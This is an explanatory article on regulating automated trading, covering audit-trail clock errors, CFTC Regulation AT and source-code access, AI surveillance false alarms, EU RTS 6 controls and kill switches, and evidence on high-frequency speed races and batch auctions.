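Broker A's report names the order it sent to exchange X, so investigators can link orders without relying on clocks. Clocks matter when investigators compare orders from firms that had no dealings with each other, for example to find out whether one trader reacted to another.

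Under the 2016 plan, exchanges must keep their clocks within 100 µs of US standard time and brokers within 50 ms. Clocks that brokers use only for manual orders may be off by a full second. If two exchanges each record an event, then

recorded gap = true gap + error of second clock − error of first clock

Suppose a large sale takes place on exchange X, and 10 µs later a trader cancels a buy order on exchange Y. Both exchanges' clocks are within the limit, but one is fast and the other is slow.

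| | True time after 10:00 | Clock error | Recorded time after 10:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale on exchange X | 500 µs | +60 µs | 560 µs |
| Cancellation on exchange Y | 510 µs | −40 µs | 470 µs |

In the records, the trader cancels 90 µs before the sale and seems to have known about it in advance.

Two exchanges' clocks can differ by up to 200 µs, so an investigator can be sure which of two events came first only if the recorded gap is larger than that. For two brokers, the gap must exceed 100 ms, long enough for a microwave signal to cross from Chicago to New Jersey about 25 times. If clock errors were spread evenly over the permitted range, events 10 µs apart on two exchanges would appear in the wrong order about 45% of the time. Guaranteeing the right order for those events would require clocks accurate to 5 µs. Many exchanges' clocks are far more accurate than the rule requires, but an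 investigator who relies on that has to check each one.

Signal travel time can sometimes show that one event did not cause another. A signal takes roughly 100 µs to travel between the main data centres in New Jersey, so a cancellation in one of them 10 µs after a sale in another cannot be a response to the sale. Both may be responses to something earlier, such as a futures price from Chicago. But a genuine response might come 110 µs after the sale, and clocks within the permitted error could still record it as coming before the sale. This problem does not arise when both events happen on the same matching engine, which numbers them in sequence.

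The SEC's latest proposal would not reduce the error allowed for brokers' clocks. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), it would require most business clocks to be accurate to within 50 ms, or one second for manual orders. Firms would have to check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the results for at least three years. These records could help an investigator estimate how far off a clock was.

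### Disputes over cost, privacy and legal authority

In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The initial 2025 budget was over $248 million. The exchanges had cut that to $188 million by November 2025 and approved a budget of $156 million for 2026. Most of the savings came from storing less data and allowing more time to link it.

Brokers complained that they had to help pay for a system they had no vote in running. FINRA, which has a vote, objected that four exchange groups held 21 of the 27 votes. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's 2023 funding plan after Citadel Securities and the American Securities Association, a financial trade group, sued. The court put its decision on hold so that the SEC could do an economic analysis, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025). A new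 plan in March 2026 split the cost equally among the exchanges, buyers' brokers and sellers' brokers, but barred charges to brokers after March 2028. The association challenged that plan within days.

A separate lawsuit in Texas, Davidson v. Atkins, challenges the SEC's authority to require the database at all. The SEC argues that its powers to demand records from exchanges and brokers, and to set up a national market system, give it that authority. In February 2026 the court extended a pause in the case until mid-July.

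Critics have largely won the privacy dispute. One of them, the head of the American Securities Association, called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs and boost control*). The original plan would have stored customers' names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers in the same system as their trades. The SEC dropped the social security numbers and full birth dates in 2020, and Americans' names and addresses in 2025. In January 2026 it stopped the collection of all customer details and allowed the exchanges to delete those already stored.

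Investigators can still follow one customer's coded number across the market, but they must ask a broker to identify the customer. Although this slows each investigation, the delay seems reasonable because it avoids keeping millions of people's details in one place, when very few of them will ever be suspects.

In April 2026 the SEC asked for public comment on whether it needed the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) at all. The law firm Katten thought the questions reflected both the industry's frustration and the SEC's broader turn towards deregulation. *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says* (Roland, 2026) reports that by August the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, planned to rescind the 2012 rule and was assessing whether his agency had the resources to oversee the system.

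The formal proposal followed on 20 November. The SEC would own the database and pay for it with money from Congress, while brokers and exchanges would keep reporting much the same data. Brokers' groups, including SIFMA in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, had asked for this. Nasdaq and the exchange company Cboe also supported funding through Congress. Comments are due by 25 January 2027. The change would make one agency answerable for the cost but would also let Congress shrink or end the database by withholding the money.

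### Regulation AT

In November 2015 the CFTC tried to regulate trading programs themselves by proposing Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT) for the futures markets, where the Market Access Rule does not apply. Firms that traded their own money with algorithms through direct electronic access would have had to register. The CFTC expected the rules to cover about 420 firms, roughly 100 of them new to registration. Trading firms, clearing members and exchanges would each have had to run pre-trade controls on the price, size and frequency of orders, and be able to cancel orders in an emergency. Firms would also have had to test and monitor their programs.

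The controls drew complaints about cost and duplication, but the fiercest argument was about source code. Each firm would have had to keep every version it used and record who changed it, when and why. The CFTC's ordinary rule on business records would have covered these records, so CFTC or Justice Department staff could have asked to see them without a subpoena.

The CFTC reasoned that futures firms had always had to open their records to inspection, and that code now contained the decisions traders used to make and write down. It also argued that after a disruption, its staff might need to see the program as it was that day, before anyone altered it. This second argument is strong, because the fault at Knight Capital lay in a change made seven years before the accident, and an investigator without old versions of the code might never have found it.

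Firms replied that code differs from other records because it reveals what they will do next. A competitor with a copy could imitate the strategy or trade against it, and the firm could not undo the leak. The firms also did not trust the government to keep the code safe, and this worry grew stronger in 2015, when hackers stole the personnel records of millions of federal employees.

The due process objection was that the 2015 proposal would have given a firm little chance to put its case to a judge before handing over its trading code, its most valuable property. A firm that considers a CFTC subpoena too broad can refuse to comply, and the CFTC must then ask a court to enforce it. The proposal would have made the code subject to routine inspection, which a firm cannot refuse without breaking the rules.

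The CFTC voted two to one in November 2016 to revise the proposal. The revision would have required commissioners to approve each request for code, known as a special call, unless staff used a subpoena. J. Christopher Giancarlo, who voted against it, argued that this still denied firms the protection of a subpoena. He became the CFTC's acting chair two months later, and the proposal went no further. The CFTC withdrew it in June 2020 and that December voted three to two to adopt three "risk principles" for exchanges instead.

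| | 2015 proposal | 2016 revision | 2020 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | About 420 trading firms, plus clearing members and exchanges | About 120 trading firms, plus clearing members and exchanges | Exchanges |
| New registration | Firms trading their own money by algorithm with direct access | The same, but only above 20,000 contracts a day on average | None |
| Pre-trade controls | At the firm, the clearing member and the exchange | At the exchange and at either the firm or the clearing member | At the exchange |
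| Access to code | Inspection on request | Commissioners' approval or a subpoena | No new power |

The first principle requires exchanges to have rules that prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading. The second requires them to put every electronic order through pre-trade controls. The third requires them to tell the CFTC promptly about significant disruptions to their trading systems and explain the causes and the remedy. For example, a cooling system failure at the Aurora data centre stopped trading on CME for about ten hours in November 2025.

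The CFTC argued that detailed rules would soon be out of date and that exchanges understood the risks of their own markets. It also believed that most exchanges already followed the principles, so the rule probably changed little. An exchange's controls catch an oversized order from any firm, including one that no regulator has registered. But the CFTC can't learn from those controls how firms test their programs, and an exchange that earns fees from its busiest traders has some reason not to question those traders closely about their testing.

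### What source code would and would not reveal

Code can be powerful evidence when an investigator already suspects a particular scheme. In November 2015, a jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia of spoofing. His programs placed large orders and cancelled them within a fraction of a second, or as soon as anyone began to trade against them. A trader who wants to buy does not normally cancel when the first seller appears, so the design was evidence of his intent. The programmer also testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". Prosecutors obtained this evidence without Regulation AT, which the CFTC proposed three weeks after the verdict.

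Prosecutors failed in 2019 to convict Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had written software for Sarao. One function in the software kept an order at the back of the queue, where it was least likely to trade. Nobody disputed what the function did, but the case depended on what Thakkar knew about Sarao's plans, which the code did not show. The judge acquitted him on one charge, the jury could not agree on the others, and prosecutors dropped the case.

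Reading code is even less useful for explaining an accident. The danger in the E-mini sale of 6 May 2010 came from the program's settings, and someone reading only the code would have seen a common type of selling program. At Knight Capital, the new code was sound, and the essential clue for the investigator was that one of the eight servers did not have it. At Citigroup, a missing data feed turned a useful warning into a message that the trader ignored.

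To replay a program's decisions, an investigator needs the exact version of the code, its settings, the positions and orders it held at the start, and every market message it received, in sequence. The CAT records the resulting orders but none of these inputs. With all of the inputs, the investigator could establish why one firm cut its quotes at 9:34 on 15 October 2014.

It is harder to tell whether that firm caused the price to reverse. Suppose three programs each cancel half their orders when the book becomes 20% thinner. If one large order removes 20% of the book, all three cancel, and the book becomes much thinner. Each rule is a sensible precaution on its own, so only a simulation of all three together would reveal the danger, and a real market has hundreds of programs that change often. Regulation AT would have let the CFTC collect code from many firms, but it included no plan to run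 such simulations.

The most useful part of the proposal may have been the requirement that firms keep old versions of their code, because a regulator can subpoena those versions after an accident only if they still exist. Firms could also have accepted this requirement more easily than inspection on request.

### AI in market surveillance

Regulators cannot read 610 billion events a day, so software selects which ones people review. Traditional surveillance programs apply fixed rules, such as flagging a trader who repeatedly cancels large sell orders just after buying, but manipulators can learn to stay below the thresholds. Machine-learning systems instead train on cases that investigators have labelled and look for similar patterns in new data.

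Nasdaq began using such a system on its US share market in 2019, and FINRA later introduced its own to look for manipulation across markets. In August 2025 the SEC set up a task force to spread the use of AI through the agency, and the CFTC announced that it was replacing a surveillance system from the 1990s with Nasdaq's software. By the start of 2026, the main US market regulators were all using automated analysis or preparing to use more of it. They have published little about how often their systems are right.

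False alarms are a serious problem because manipulation is rare. Suppose a system examines a million trading patterns a day, of which 100 are manipulative. If it catches 90% of those and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest, it produces 90 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so investigators would have to reject about 110 false alerts for each correct one. For half the alerts to be correct, the system could wrongly flag only about one legitimate pattern in 11,000. Citigroup's traders learned to click through warnings that were usually wrong, and investigators could develop the same habit.

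A system trained on past cases also tends to find the kinds of manipulation that investigators have already caught. Other systems look for any unusual trading. They may reveal a new kind of manipulation, but they also flag honest firms trying a new strategy. A high score from either kind of system is a reason to open an investigation, but it is very weak evidence of intent. A person still has to work out what the trader did and persuade a court that it was deliberate.

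AI could also change the argument about regulators' access to source code. Reading a large trading program once took specialists weeks, so a regulator with few programmers could not have made much use of an archive. Current AI models can examine such programs quickly and help build simulations of how several would interact. This makes the code more valuable to regulators, but also to any competitor who obtains a stolen copy.

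## European and British rules for supervising trading algorithms

In January 2018, while Regulation AT was stalled in the United States, the European Union began imposing similar duties on firms that trade by algorithm. Article 17 of its Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) contains the main duties, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known in the industry as RTS 6, adds the details. Britain kept these rules when it left the EU, and the FCA's handbook entry *MiFID RTS 6* lists the standard as part of UK law. Firms must understand, test, limit and monitor their own programs, and be able to stop them. Supervisors check this work largely from documents and do not approve individual programs.

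### Legal definitions and authorisation

Under Article 4(1)(39) of MiFID II, trading is algorithmic if a computer, with limited or no human intervention, automatically determines at least one detail of an order, such as whether or when to send it, its price, its size, or how to manage it afterwards. The definition excludes systems that only route orders to a trading venue (an exchange or similar market) and systems that process orders without setting any of these details.

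Trading can count as algorithmic even when a person approves the order, according to ESMA's non-binding guidance, *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). If a program proposes buying 5,000 shares at €20.10 and a trader clicks to accept, the trading is algorithmic because the program chose the size and price. If the program only reports that the share looks cheap, and the trader decides everything else and places the order by hand, the trading is not algorithmic. ESMA considers professional trading without algorithms an exception today.

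Article 4(1)(40) defines high-frequency trading more narrowly, with three conditions. The firm must use equipment intended to reduce latency, such as co-located servers or high-speed direct electronic access. Its system must handle individual orders without human intervention. The firm must also send a large number of orders, quotes or cancellations. A separate EU regulation sets the threshold at an average of two messages a second in any one liquid product, or four a second across all liquid products on a venue.

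Over an eight-and-a-half-hour trading day, those rates come to 61,200 and 122,400 messages. One of the fastest sessions on Eurex's T7 system could send 61,200 messages in about four minutes, so the legal category includes firms far slower than those that react in nanoseconds. The category also does not depend on how long a firm holds its positions.

A firm that trades only its own money often doesn't need a licence, but Article 2(1)(d) of MiFID II excludes high-frequency traders from this exemption. Any firm that trades algorithmically, at any speed, must also notify its national supervisor under Article 17(2). The supervisor may demand a description of the firm's strategies, limits, controls and tests, and may ask for further information at any time. It could probably use that last power to ask for source code in a particular case, but MiFID II does not make code a routine business record,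 which the CFTC had wanted to do.

### Staff knowledge, testing and release

Article 2 of RTS 6 requires a firm's compliance staff to have "at least a general understanding" of how its algorithms work and to stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know the technical details. At all times, they must either have access to the kill switch or be able to reach someone who does. Article 3 requires risk and compliance staff to have enough authority to challenge the traders.

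Before a firm uses a new or substantially changed algorithm, Article 5 requires it to test the algorithm and have someone chosen by senior management authorise its use. The tests must ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working in stressed markets. Article 7 requires the firm to run these tests on systems separate from those it trades with. Article 6 also requires the firm to check that the algorithm communicates properly with the exchange and reads the exchange's data correctly.

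Many firms test an algorithm by replaying prices from a past crisis. The replay can show how the algorithm would have responded to the crisis, but not how other traders would have responded to the algorithm, because the recorded prices stay the same even if it sells 10,000 contracts. This kind of test could not have revealed the feedback between the E-mini program and the market on 6 May 2010. A simulation in which other traders react could reveal such feedback, but the firm would have to guess how competitors' programs behave.

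Article 5(7) requires firms to record every material software change, including what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. Firms decide what counts as material, and ESMA warns that small adjustments can add up to a large change that nobody has tested. A firm that retested only after changes of 10% or more could raise an order size by 9% ten times and end up with orders 2.4 times as large. ESMA also says firms should consider new tests when they retrain a machine-learning component.

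Article 8 requires limits on the number of products a newly released algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions and the number of venues it uses. Article 11 requires a designated person to review any material change to the live trading systems before it is made. Such a review might not have prevented the accident at Knight Capital, where the mistake happened during installation.

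### Automatic limits on orders

Firms must have all the controls in the table. The last column shows how each control applies to a runaway program that sends 1,000 orders a second, all at normal sizes and prices.

| Control | What it does | Effect on the runaway program |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar, Article 15(1)(a) | Blocks orders outside a set price range | None until the price leaves the range |
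| Maximum value and volume, Article 15(1)(b) and (c) | Block unusually large orders | None, because each order is small |
| Message limit, Article 15(1)(d) | Prevents an excessive number of messages | Holds it back if the limit is below 1,000 a second |
| Execution throttle, Article 15(3) | Disables the system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person restarts it | Stops it at that number |
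| Risk thresholds, Article 15(5) | Block or cancel orders that endanger the firm's own limits | Stop it when the position becomes too large |

The European Commission lets firms set their own limits, so a firm can have every required control and still set the limits too high to be useful. ESMA expects firms to justify their limits with data and to count how often each control acts. A limit that has never blocked an order may be too loose, and staff will be tempted to raise one that blocks orders every hour.

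ESMA also wants limits on the original order, on each smaller order a program splits it into, and on the running total of those smaller orders. Knight's order router had no working check on that total.

Under Article 15(6), if a firm's controls block an order, the firm may release it only in exceptional circumstances and only for that specific trade. The risk management function must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it. ESMA adds that traders must not be able to override these hard blocks themselves or evade them by splitting an order.

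ESMA also strongly recommends soft blocks, set at lower levels, and wants traders to take an active step to override them, such as re-entering the order's details. Retyping would catch typing errors but not every misunderstanding. The Citigroup trader who typed 58 million into the wrong box in 2022 could have made the same mistake again. Asking for the order's total value in euros or dollars would be a better test.

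### What a five-second alert can catch

Under Article 16, the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk control function must both monitor it in real time. ESMA does not regard the head of the trading desk as independent. Article 16(5) requires the monitoring system to raise an alert within five seconds of the relevant event.

The table applies that deadline to the runaway program. It assumes that each order is worth $6,000, the average implied by the SEC's 2010 example of a faulty program, and that the throttle is set at 500 executions of one order each.

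| Event | Time since the fault began | Orders sent | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The throttle disables the program | 0.5 seconds | 500 | $3 million |
| The latest permitted alert appears | 5 seconds | 5,000 | $30 million |
| A person stops the program ten seconds after the alert | 15 seconds | 15,000 | $90 million |
| A person stops it a minute after the alert | 65 seconds | 65,000 | $390 million |

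Even these figures hold only if the first faulty order counts as the relevant event. If the firm sets its alert to trigger at the 20,000th order, the five seconds start only then, and the alert may appear 25 seconds after the fault began. Only an automatic limit can keep the damage small then.

Monitoring is more useful against slow faults. Suppose a program is meant to buy and sell equally but only buys, sending two orders a second for €10,000 each. No single order looks wrong, and the message rate is tiny. After an hour the firm would own €72 million of shares, unless a position limit stopped the program first. A person watching the position could notice the pattern within minutes, and a five-second delay in an alert would allow only ten more orders. People can also compare activity across markets, while a limit on one exchange covers only that exchange.

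The rules set no deadline in seconds for staff to respond to an alert. Staff must act "in a timely manner" and start remedial action "as soon as possible". A fixed limit would be hard to justify, because some alerts need investigation and a hasty shutdown can do harm. But at Citigroup in 2022, alerts appeared within seconds and the covering desk did not act on them, so fast alerts achieve little if nobody has the time and authority to respond.

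### The kill switch

Article 12 requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders on every venue where it trades. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. Without that information, a firm with one faulty program might have to cancel the orders from all of them.

Because a program can keep sending new orders after its existing ones are cancelled, Article 14 requires arrangements for shutting down an algorithm or a whole trading system, and for managing the orders and positions that remain. It also requires a policy on when to use the kill switch, guidance that Knight's technology team did not have.

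Article 14(3) requires that the shutdown not create disorderly trading, which can be difficult for a large market maker. If it supplies 30% of the buy orders in a share and cancels all of them while the price is falling, sellers will push the price down further. The person in charge has to weigh that risk against the risk of letting a faulty program keep running, which is a reason to settle the policy in advance.

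### The yearly self-assessment and order records

Article 9 requires the firm to review its algorithms, controls and compliance every year. The risk management function writes a validation report, internal auditors, if there are any, examine it, and senior management approves it. The firm must then correct any weaknesses. This gives senior managers more to examine than Knight's certificate of compliance did. But the firm is still assessing itself, and the report will not include a fault that nobody has thought of.

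The review includes a stress test under Article 10, in which a firm must run its systems at twice the highest message count and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. If those months were calm, a crisis may exceed the levels tested.

Under Article 28, high-frequency firms must also record every order immediately after sending it and keep the records for five years. Each record includes a code for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision, and its format allows timestamps to the microsecond. A separate EU standard requires these firms' clocks to be accurate to within 100 µs. The US audit trail allows brokers 50 ms, which is 500 times as much.

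Each firm keeps its own records, and the EU has no single database of orders like the one in the United States, so an investigator who suspects several firms has to obtain and combine their records. The identification code in a record shows which algorithm was used but not why it made its decision, and RTS 6 does not expressly require firms to keep every old version of their software.

### Firms based outside the EU

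A trading firm outside the EU often reaches an EU exchange through a broker's direct electronic access. Under Article 20, all the client's orders must pass through controls that the broker sets and the client cannot change. The broker must examine the client's strategies, systems and disciplinary history before granting access, and reassess its controls every year. If the client is not an investment firm under MiFID II, ESMA holds the broker solely responsible for compliance.

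Suppose a firm in Singapore trades in Frankfurt through a bank in Paris. The French supervisor oversees the bank, which can stop the firm's orders at any time. If the firm lets a client in Dubai trade through the same connection, Article 21(4) requires the bank to distinguish the client's orders from the others, but not to know who the client is. The bank can still block a dangerous order, but an investigator who wants to know why someone sent it has to work back through two foreign firms.

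If an EU firm uses an algorithm from a supplier outside the EU, the EU firm alone is responsible for compliance. ESMA expects the firm to be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. But stopping a program is much easier than understanding it, so the firm may have to rely on the supplier's contractual promise that its code meets the rules.

ESMA is less clear about cases where one firm's program generates an order and another firm executes it. The law firm CMS notes in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that ESMA seems to make the executing firm responsible, and that it is unclear how this would work in practice. The executing firm can limit the orders it receives, but it may know nothing about how the first firm tested its program.

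### What supervisors found

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) covered ten firms that trade their own money. The FCA read their self-assessments and supporting documents and met them to discuss particular areas. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Most had a complete list of their algorithms, and firms released new ones slowly, often starting with small pilot trades.

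The weaknesses were mainly in how well people understood and managed the systems. At some firms, compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the traders effectively. Some firms' simulations were unsophisticated or did not seem to cover a wide range of market conditions. Firms that bought algorithms relied on the vendors' tests, and some did not understand well how the vendors had developed the algorithms. At some firms, a few people handled a large volume of alerts about possible market abuse.

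In 2018, the FCA called for better documentation of testing. Its 2025 review found that self-assessments had improved since then, but some firms still had no formal testing policy. After the review, the FCA asked two of the firms for attestations, which are formal assurances that they would meet the requirements, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request.

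The review is more reassuring about the existence of automatic limits than about how well they would work. The FCA mostly assessed documents and does not report testing the limits itself. The sample was also small, at ten firms, and did not include banks that execute clients' orders.

ESMA and the national supervisors carried out a wider review in 2024, prompted by the 2022 crash that followed Citigroup's mistaken order. Most firms had made pre-trade controls part of their trading and risk management, but ESMA found that firms applied and governed the controls in different ways that were "not always robust". ESMA responded with its 2026 briefing. The briefing is guidance, so firms are not bound by it and do not have to explain why they depart from it, but national supervisors can use it to decide what to inspect.

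### The reach of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to some trading algorithms but adds few duties. A program that has learned from data may meet the Act's definition of an AI system, but one that only follows rules written by people generally does not, no matter how fast it trades. For systems that meet the definition, the duties depend on how the system is used and are strictest for uses the Act classes as high-risk.

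Trading is not on the high-risk list. CMS points out that the list does include credit scoring and life and health insurance pricing, where a system makes decisions about individuals. A trading system that deals directly with people, such as by taking their instructions in conversation, may have to tell them that they are using AI, but this duty does not apply to a system that exchanges messages only with a matching engine.

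ESMA notes that the EU reviews the high-risk list every year, so trading could be added. CMS objects that adding trading would reduce innovation and make EU markets less competitive. The case for doing so is that a faulty trading system can harm many people who never agreed to use it. But MiFID II already requires testing, limits and monitoring, so a high-risk label would partly duplicate existing rules.

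For now, supervisors rely on those rules. Compliance staff must understand the algorithms, and ESMA interprets this to mean that algorithms, including those that use AI, should be explainable. This goes further than the text of Article 2, which requires only a general understanding. A firm could argue that its staff understand in general how a neural network learns, even though nobody can explain why it sent a particular order.

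### Changes and proposals in 2026

National supervisors have begun to apply ESMA's briefing. The Dutch regulator, the AFM, announced in *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified* (2026) that it would request validation reports from some firms and banks in the third quarter. It expects their algorithms to be explainable and auditable. Two weeks later, it warned that AI-driven systems can contribute to market manipulation without explicit coordination, according to TradeInformer's *Dutch regulator AFM warns AI-driven trading raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight*.

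The AFM reduced paperwork at the same time. Firms now need to notify it only when they start or stop algorithmic trading on a Dutch venue, or start or stop offering direct electronic access. They may also leave Articles 14 and 18 of RTS 6, on business continuity and IT security, out of their yearly self-assessment. The AFM says a newer EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), covers those subjects.

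Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA regulatory priorities report 2026 wholesale markets and wholesale buy side* (2026) reports that Britain's FCA is reviewing whether its conduct rules for wholesale markets are clear and proportionate. The FCA also expects firms to keep their trading controls robust. CMS's *FCA outlines Regulatory Priorities for Wholesale Markets, and announces new initiatives* reports that firms reported 170 operational incidents to the FCA in 2025, and that outside suppliers were the root cause of 26% of them. Not all of these incidents were trading failures, but they strengthen the case for checking a vendor's assurances.

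The FCA's most specific proposals, made in July 2026, mainly concern exchanges. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* (2026) reports that the FCA would move provisions of RTS 7, the standard for exchanges' systems, into its own rulebook and add guidance on outages. It would also abolish RTS 8, which governs agreements between exchanges and algorithmic market makers. The consultation closed on 16 October, and the FCA expects to publish its final policy in the first half of 2027.

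Under RTS 8, a firm whose algorithms make a market for at least half of the trading day must generally sign an agreement to keep quoting except in extreme conditions. The Paris data from 2013 are mixed on whether such agreements keep market makers buying when prices fall.

### Disputes over risk and burden

In her Oxford doctoral thesis, *Regulating algorithmic trading in the new capital markets*, Martins Pereira (2020) argues that the EU regime misjudges where the risks lie. She objects, for example, that the legal definition of algorithmic trading leaves out some simple execution algorithms, which carry out someone's earlier decision to buy or sell. She argues that these are not necessarily safer than other algorithms and wants the definition to cover all of them.

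The American accidents support her objection. A simple execution program sold the E-minis on 6 May 2010, and Knight's losses came from a system for routing orders. ESMA has since answered much of the objection by treating programs as algorithmic if they split orders, time them or adjust their prices. But its interpretation is not binding, and routers that only choose a venue remain outside the definition, even though a faulty one could send the same order repeatedly.

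Martins Pereira also objects to treating high-frequency trading as one category, because its strategies have different benefits and risks. For example, a market maker that updates its quotes three times a second exceeds the message threshold, but a firm that sends one aggressive order a second in the same share does not, even though its orders may move the price more. She would abolish the category and apply the necessary rules to all firms that trade their own money with direct access to the market.

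However, supervisors can count messages much more easily than they could classify strategies, because the same program may offer to buy one moment and trade against other firms' quotes the next. Most of RTS 6 also applies to every algorithmic trader. High-frequency firms mainly face extra duties on authorisation and order records, so abolishing the high-frequency category would change less than the argument implies.

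Her remaining objection is to the specific examples of manipulation by algorithm in EU law. She considers them unnecessary because, in her view, algorithms have not meaningfully increased the risk of market manipulation. But Navinder Sarao's program changed his misleading orders far more often than he could have by hand. Automation made this kind of manipulation easier to sustain, even if the general ban already covered it.

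Despite these objections, Martins Pereira praises the regime as comprehensive and proportionate and proposes only small changes. She does object that the rules impose onerous requirements on all high-frequency firms, whatever their strategy. On the related question of scope, CMS argues that ESMA overlooks the many investment firms with no direct connection to a trading venue when it concludes that most firms dealing for themselves trade algorithmically.

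ESMA says firms with simple trading can do less testing, and the FCA found that smaller firms already wrote shorter self-assessments. Other investors also bear part of the cost when a faulty program moves prices, which is a good reason not to leave the controls entirely to firms. But neither supervisor's review measured whether the rules have made such accidents rarer, or compared the rules' benefits with what firms spend on compliance.

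The case for less paperwork is strongest where two laws require a firm to describe the same arrangements, but even there a cut can remove something useful. Dutch firms may now leave Article 14 out of their self-assessment. It overlaps with DORA on business continuity, but it also requires a policy on using the kill switch. A general review of IT resilience could easily fail to cover who may stop a trading program and at what level of loss.

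## Rules that slow trading or move the servers

European and British rules govern how firms test and supervise fast trading programs, but they don't slow trading. Some economists, exchanges and governments have tried to reduce the advantage of speed. Economists have proposed replacing continuous trading with auctions, exchanges have delayed orders by a fraction of a millisecond, and brokers in China have been told to move traders' servers out of the exchanges' data centres. These measures were mostly meant to make trading fairer or cheaper rather than easier to oversee.

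### Why a lead of any size pays

Most exchanges trade continuously, meaning the matching engine handles orders one at a time as they arrive. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue that this design is flawed. When public news changes the value of a share, market makers race to cancel their old quotes before other fast firms can trade against them, which the paper calls sniping. Because the engine has to take one message first, a market maker racing nine equally fast rivals loses nine times in ten.

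Market makers recover these losses by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. In the simplest form of the model, competition sets the gap, s, so that

investors' orders per minute × s/2 = price jumps per minute × (size of jump − s/2)

The left side is what a market maker earns from investors. The right side is the total profit from sniping, because a firm that makes a market also gives up the chance to snipe. With ten investor orders and one 10-cent jump a minute, s/2 is 10/11 of a cent, so the gap s is about 1.8 cents. Sniping causes the entire gap, since market makers in the model have no other costs.

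Faster equipment doesn't reduce the profit available from a price difference between markets. Budish and colleagues compared E-mini S&P 500 futures with SPY, a fund that holds the shares in that index. A typical price difference between the two lasted 97 ms in 2005 and 7 ms in 2011, but the average profit from each one barely changed.

### Two traders 5 microseconds apart

The three economists propose frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, without displaying them. It then executes all trades at the single price where supply meets demand. Unfilled orders wait for the next auction.

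Suppose a market maker is offering 1,000 shares at €50.02 when news lifts their value to €50.10. Firm A's order to buy reaches the exchange 5 µs before firm B's, and both arrive before the market maker's message cancelling the offer.

| | Continuous trading | Auction every 100 ms |
|---|---|---|
| When A's lead decides who buys | Every time | When an auction closes between the two orders, about 1 time in 20,000 |
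| Usual price | €50.02 | About €50.10 |
| Average value of the lead to A | €80 | 0.4 cents |

The two orders nearly always fall into the same auction. If A bids €50.02, B can win by bidding €50.03, so the bidding rises until the profit is gone. The market maker then sells at a fair price even if it doesn't cancel in time. A large lead would still be worth having, because a firm that is 50 ms late misses half the auctions, but saving 5 µs would not justify building a new radio link.

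### Speed races on the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary market data cannot show how often such races happen, because they leave out the losers' failed attempts to trade or cancel. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used the messages that firms exchanged with the London Stock Exchange, which include those attempts. According to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, the sample held 2.2 billion messages covering every share in the FTSE 350 index for 43 trading days in autumn 2015. The researchers looked for several firms acting on the same price so close together in time that the later ones could not have been responding to the first.

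Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill found about one race a minute in each FTSE 100 share. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 µs and accounted for about 20% of trading volume. Six firms had more than 80% of the wins and losses. The average race was worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest step by which a price can move). The researchers estimated that races overall cost roughly 0.5 basis points of the value traded, or 50p on a £10,000 trade, and that ending them would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%.

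They also estimated that races are worth nearly $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. That figure is much less certain than the London ones because it extrapolates from about two months of trading on one exchange to markets with different rules and traders. Another reason for caution is that Budish is a leading advocate of batch auctions. But the failed messages are direct evidence that the races happen, which earlier work could only infer.

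### Evidence that fast trading lowers costs

Other studies found that automation made trading cheaper. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) examined the New York Stock Exchange's gradual introduction of automatic quote updates in 2003. Algorithmic trading increased, and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed, mainly in large companies' shares. *Trading Fast and Slow* (Brogaard and colleagues, 2015) examined an optional upgrade to co-location in Stockholm. The buyers were mostly market makers, and trading conditions improved even for firms that were not co-located.

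A Canadian fee change comes closer to testing the effect of slowing traders down. In April 2012, Canadian regulators began charging firms according to the number of messages they sent. Malinova, Park and Riordan, in *Do Retail Traders Suffer from High Frequency Traders?*, found that message traffic fell by 30% and the gap between buying and selling prices grew by 9%.

Shkilko and Sokolov, however, found in *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* (2020) that trading costs fell when rain disrupted the microwave links between Chicago and New Jersey and the fastest firms lost their speed advantage.

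These findings are compatible. A market maker with a fast connection can update its quotes in time, so it can offer better prices, but it becomes more cautious when a rival is faster. The same firm is often both a market maker and a faster rival to others. It is fairly well established that HFT costs investors less than the manual trading it replaced, but this doesn't show that continuous trading costs less than auctions would.

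### Objections to batch auctions

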